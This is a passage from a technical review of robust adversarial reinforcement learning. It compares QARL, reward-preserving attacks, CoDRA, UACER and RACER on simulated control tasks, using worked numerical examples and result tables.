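*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. Suppose crossing it takes 20 steps and any slip is fatal. If the adversary has a 2% chance of causing a slip at each step, 67% of crossings succeed. At 10%, 12% succeed, and at 30%, about one in 1,250 does. The policy then almost never earns a reward for crossing, so it has almost nothing to learn from. On open ground, the same 30% might only slow it down a little, so no single limit on the adversary's strength suits both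 places.

*Taming the Adversary* points out that the adversary may also learn faster than the policy. This is probably because knocking a robot over is easier than learning to walk. The problem is separate from the collusion in PAIRED, where the generator gave the two agents different conditions.

### Starting with a partly random adversary

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, begin with an adversary that acts nearly at random and gradually make it more deliberate. Their method, QARL, gives the adversary a bonus for randomness with weight $\alpha$, called the temperature. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

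$$\nu(b|s)\propto e^{-J(s,b)/\alpha}$$

where $J(s,b)$ is the policy's expected return after that action. Suppose one push leaves the policy with a return of 100 and another leaves it with 60. The adversary chooses the more harmful push 51% of the time at $\alpha=1{,}000$, 60% at $\alpha=100$ and 98% at $\alpha=10$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the game becomes the ordinary one that RARL tries to solve.

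QARL draws temperatures from a probability distribution that it shifts towards zero during training. Each shift must keep the policy's estimated return above a threshold, and a KL limit prevents abrupt changes. The adversary therefore becomes stronger only as the policy learns to withstand it.

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with four other adversarial methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. CAT raises the adversary's strength on a schedule set by hand. The force curriculum uses QARL's automatic schedule to raise the limit on force instead. The noisy method comes from Kamalaruban and colleagues. The table gives the average change relative to soft actor-critic without an adversary. The first column shows tests against an adversary newly trained to defeat the finished policy, and the second shows tests with changed physical properties and no adversary.

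| Method | Against a new adversary | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Noisy method | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The force curriculum is the most informative baseline because its poor results suggest that a gradual start is not enough. Early in training, a policy may learn more from strong random pushes than from weak, well-aimed ones, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

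In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL's policy failed to reach the goal, but QARL's policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground while moving with the others, and it withstood wind four times as strong as in training.

QARL needs extra rollouts to estimate the return at different temperatures, and someone has to choose the return threshold for each environment. Its advantage is also less certain than it appears from the table. When *UACER* repeated the test against a newly trained adversary on four tasks with five seeds, QARL and RARL scored about the same.

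### Keeping part of the return achievable

Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the attack to the state instead of the stage of training. At each state and action, they require that a policy adapted to the attack could still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}}\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Here $Q_{\text{normal}}$ is the best achievable return without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable return under the worst permitted attack. The share $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to QARL's temperature. If $Q_{\text{normal}}=100$, $Q_{\text{worst}}=20$ and $\alpha=0.6$, a return of at least 68 must remain achievable.

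In the bridge example, suppose the strongest attack causes slips 30% of the time. With $\alpha=0.6$, about 60% of crossings must still succeed, so the attack may cause slips on at most 2.5% of steps. On open ground, if each slip causes the same small delay, the same rule allows slips on 12% of steps.

The optimal returns are unknown in larger tasks, so the practical method trains two additional value networks to estimate the return at different attack strengths. At each step, it evaluates 40 candidate strengths and finds the largest that meets the requirement. It then draws the actual strength at random, with about 99% of draws falling below that value and the average at roughly a fifth of it.

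Schott and colleagues compared ways of choosing the attack strength during training, but only on HalfCheetah, with three seeds and attacks on the robot's observations. They trained a policy normally for 20 million steps, then fine-tuned it under attack for another 30 million. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Drawing strengths uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the adaptive method with $\alpha=0.6$ achieved higher returns at every tested strength and without an attack. With two other kinds of attack, some simpler baselines did slightly better than the adaptive method at particular strengths.

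It is encouraging that the method preserved performance under normal conditions, since robust training often lowers it. However, Schott and colleagues did not test a version for attacks on the dynamics, which they leave to future work.

### Making force costly for the adversary

CoDRA, the method in *Taming the Adversary*, changes what the adversary maximises. The new objective is the policy's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force:

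$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\big]}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost and $w_t$ the adversary's force at step $t$. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator. If this raises the policy's cost from 10 to 30, RARL's adversary gains from pushing harder, but CoDRA's does not, because its ratio falls by a quarter.

Used as written, the ratio would favour tiny forces, because the policy has some cost even when no force is applied. The implementation avoids this by adding 1 to the quantities that scale each update. It needs another value network for the squared force, but the designer does not have to choose a weight for a force penalty.

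The experiments used 20 seeds per method on two pendulum tasks. The harder task is to balance two linked poles on a cart, and a fall ends the attempt with a penalty. After training, *Taming the Adversary* replaced the adversary with constant sideways pushes, or changed the masses without any push. The table gives the average cost on the harder task, where lower is better.

| Test | CoDRA | Best other method |
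|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| Push of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| Push of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Push of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine mass combinations | 0.89 | 1.28 (random pushes) |
| Lower pole half as heavy, upper twice | 6.17 | 1.65 (replaced actions) |

CoDRA's advantage is large up to a push of 4, where its policies fell in 8% of attempts. Its lead over RARL is marginal at a push of 6, which exceeds the adversary's training limit of 5.

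CoDRA's robustness to force carried over unevenly to changed masses. It had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations, but did badly when the weight was concentrated at the top. A method whose adversary replaced 10% of the policy's actions did significantly better in that case. Over the whole mass grid, CoDRA's lead over random pushes was not statistically significant.

On the easier single-pole task, CoDRA had no clear advantage. Its average cost without a push was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for training without disturbances, but its runs varied so much that the gap was not significant. In the worst mass combination, domain randomisation did better than CoDRA, with a cost of 11.78 against 16.67. *Taming the Adversary* suggests that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would cause falls that the policy can't recover from.

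The comparison with random pushes has the same weakness as the comparison in the planetary landing experiments. The random pushes used in training changed at every step, so it is unclear whether constant random pushes would have worked as well as a learned adversary.

### Noisy value estimates

Even a suitably limited adversary keeps changing, which makes it hard to estimate how good an action is. Soft actor-critic limits overestimation by training two value networks, called critics, and using the lower of their estimates. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, and the one used may then be far too low.

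UACER trains five critics for each player and combines their estimates as

$$Q=\text{mean}+\beta\cdot\text{standard deviation}$$

where $\beta$ falls from 1 to about 0.19 during training. If the critics estimate 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the combined value is 107.9 at the start and 101.5 at the end. The policy is therefore more willing to try uncertain actions early on.

RACER, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, keeps two critics and makes two other changes. One restrains the adversary when the robot is already in danger, by making its reward

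$$r_{\text{adv}}=-(r+R(s))$$

where $r$ is the policy's reward and $R(s)$ measures the danger, such as how far a walker's torso has dropped below a set height. Suppose the policy earns 0.8 per step upright and 0.2 when nearly fallen, and the danger term is 0.5 in the second case. An ordinary adversary gains 0.6 per step by bringing the walker down, but RACER's gains only 0.1. The designer has to choose the danger measures and thresholds for each robot. The game is also no longer zero-sum, so it loses the worst-case guarantee.

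The other change penalises disagreement between the critics:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4S}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates and $S$ is their average size. RACER uses $\lambda=10^{-4}$, which is extremely weak. If $S=50$ and the critics are 2.5 too high and 2.5 too low, the penalty is about a millionth of the ordinary training loss.

Scores showed no clear pattern across five values of $\lambda$, including zero. On the running task for a two-legged walker, they were 214 with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), 239 at $10^{-5}$, 264 at $10^{-4}$, 205 at $10^{-3}$ and 216 at $10^{-2}$. The spread between seeds was around 50, so the apparent optimum at $10^{-4}$ could easily be due to chance.

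Both papers tested the finished policies against a newly trained adversary, with five seeds per task. They share two tasks, Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, and report identical numbers for the older methods on both.

| Method | Cartpole swing-up | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| Noisy method | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
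| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |
| RACER | not tested | 300 ± 47 | not tested | 310 ± 27 |

*UACER* labels the spreads as standard errors, while the RACER paper labels the same figures as standard deviations. They must be standard deviations, because the cartpole column includes a spread larger than its mean. Cartpole returns can't be negative, and the standard error of five non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean.

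UACER's gains on the first three tasks are large compared with the variation between runs, but its lead on Cheetah-Run is not. *UACER* also measured how much performance dropped from one evaluation to the next during training. UACER had the smallest average drop of all methods on the first three tasks. On the cartpole task, for example, its average drop was 17%, compared with 36% for QARL. On Cheetah-Run it was 7.7%, worse than soft actor-critic's 4.5%.

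In *UACER*, removing the formula that combines the critics hurt performance the most, and using more than five critics brought no consistent gain. With five, the method has to update two and a half times as many critics as soft actor-critic. *UACER* argues that running them in parallel keeps training time from rising much, but it gives no timings.

RACER's results are much less convincing because all its gains over the best older method are smaller than the spread between seeds. Outside the two shared tasks, it scored 190 ± 191 on a task where a hopping robot had to stand, compared with 153 ± 112 for RARL. On a cartpole balancing task, it tied with RARL and QARL near the maximum score.

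### Comparisons between the remedies

Most of these papers compare their remedy only with older methods. UACER and RACER are the main exceptions, since both build on QARL and use it as a baseline. Both also improved RARL when added to it directly. The same team published RACER nine months after UACER but did not compare the two. In an indirect comparison on their shared tasks, UACER leads on Walker-Run and the two are level on Cheetah-Run.

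These papers don't compare CoDRA or reward-preserving attacks with QARL. CoDRA's tests use constant pushes and changed masses, while Schott and colleagues' tests of reward-preserving attacks use false observations, so the scores can't be combined into a ranking. The discriminator remedies appear to work together, since C-GAIL improved on GAIL-DAC in the main experiment and GAIL-DAC already uses a gradient penalty.

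| Failure | Sign during training | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and discriminator overshoot | Return reaches the expert's level, then swings | C-GAIL's penalty | Good in simulation: five bodies and five Atari games, but no guarantee for the practical version |
| Reward changes too sharply | Off-policy GAIL hardly learns | Gradient penalty | Good: a much larger study agrees, though other regularisers often do as well |
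| Discriminator uses irrelevant features | Near-perfect accuracy with a flat reward, or swings in one feature | Control over what the discriminator receives | Limited: helped in story writing and music, but the right input depends on the task |
| Adversary too strong | Policy rarely earns a reward | QARL | Mixed: clear gains on 15 tasks, but no clear lead over RARL in a later test on four |
| Adversary too strong | Policy rarely earns a reward | Reward-preserving attacks | Preliminary: one body, three seeds, false observations only |
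| Adversary too strong | Forces grow and the policy keeps falling | CoDRA | Good on one pendulum task, no clear benefit on another |
| Noisy value estimates | Critics disagree and returns drop between evaluations | UACER | Moderate: large gains on three of four tasks, with five seeds |
| Noisy values and attacks in dangerous states | Critics disagree and the robot is often near a fall | RACER | Weak: gains smaller than the spread between seeds |
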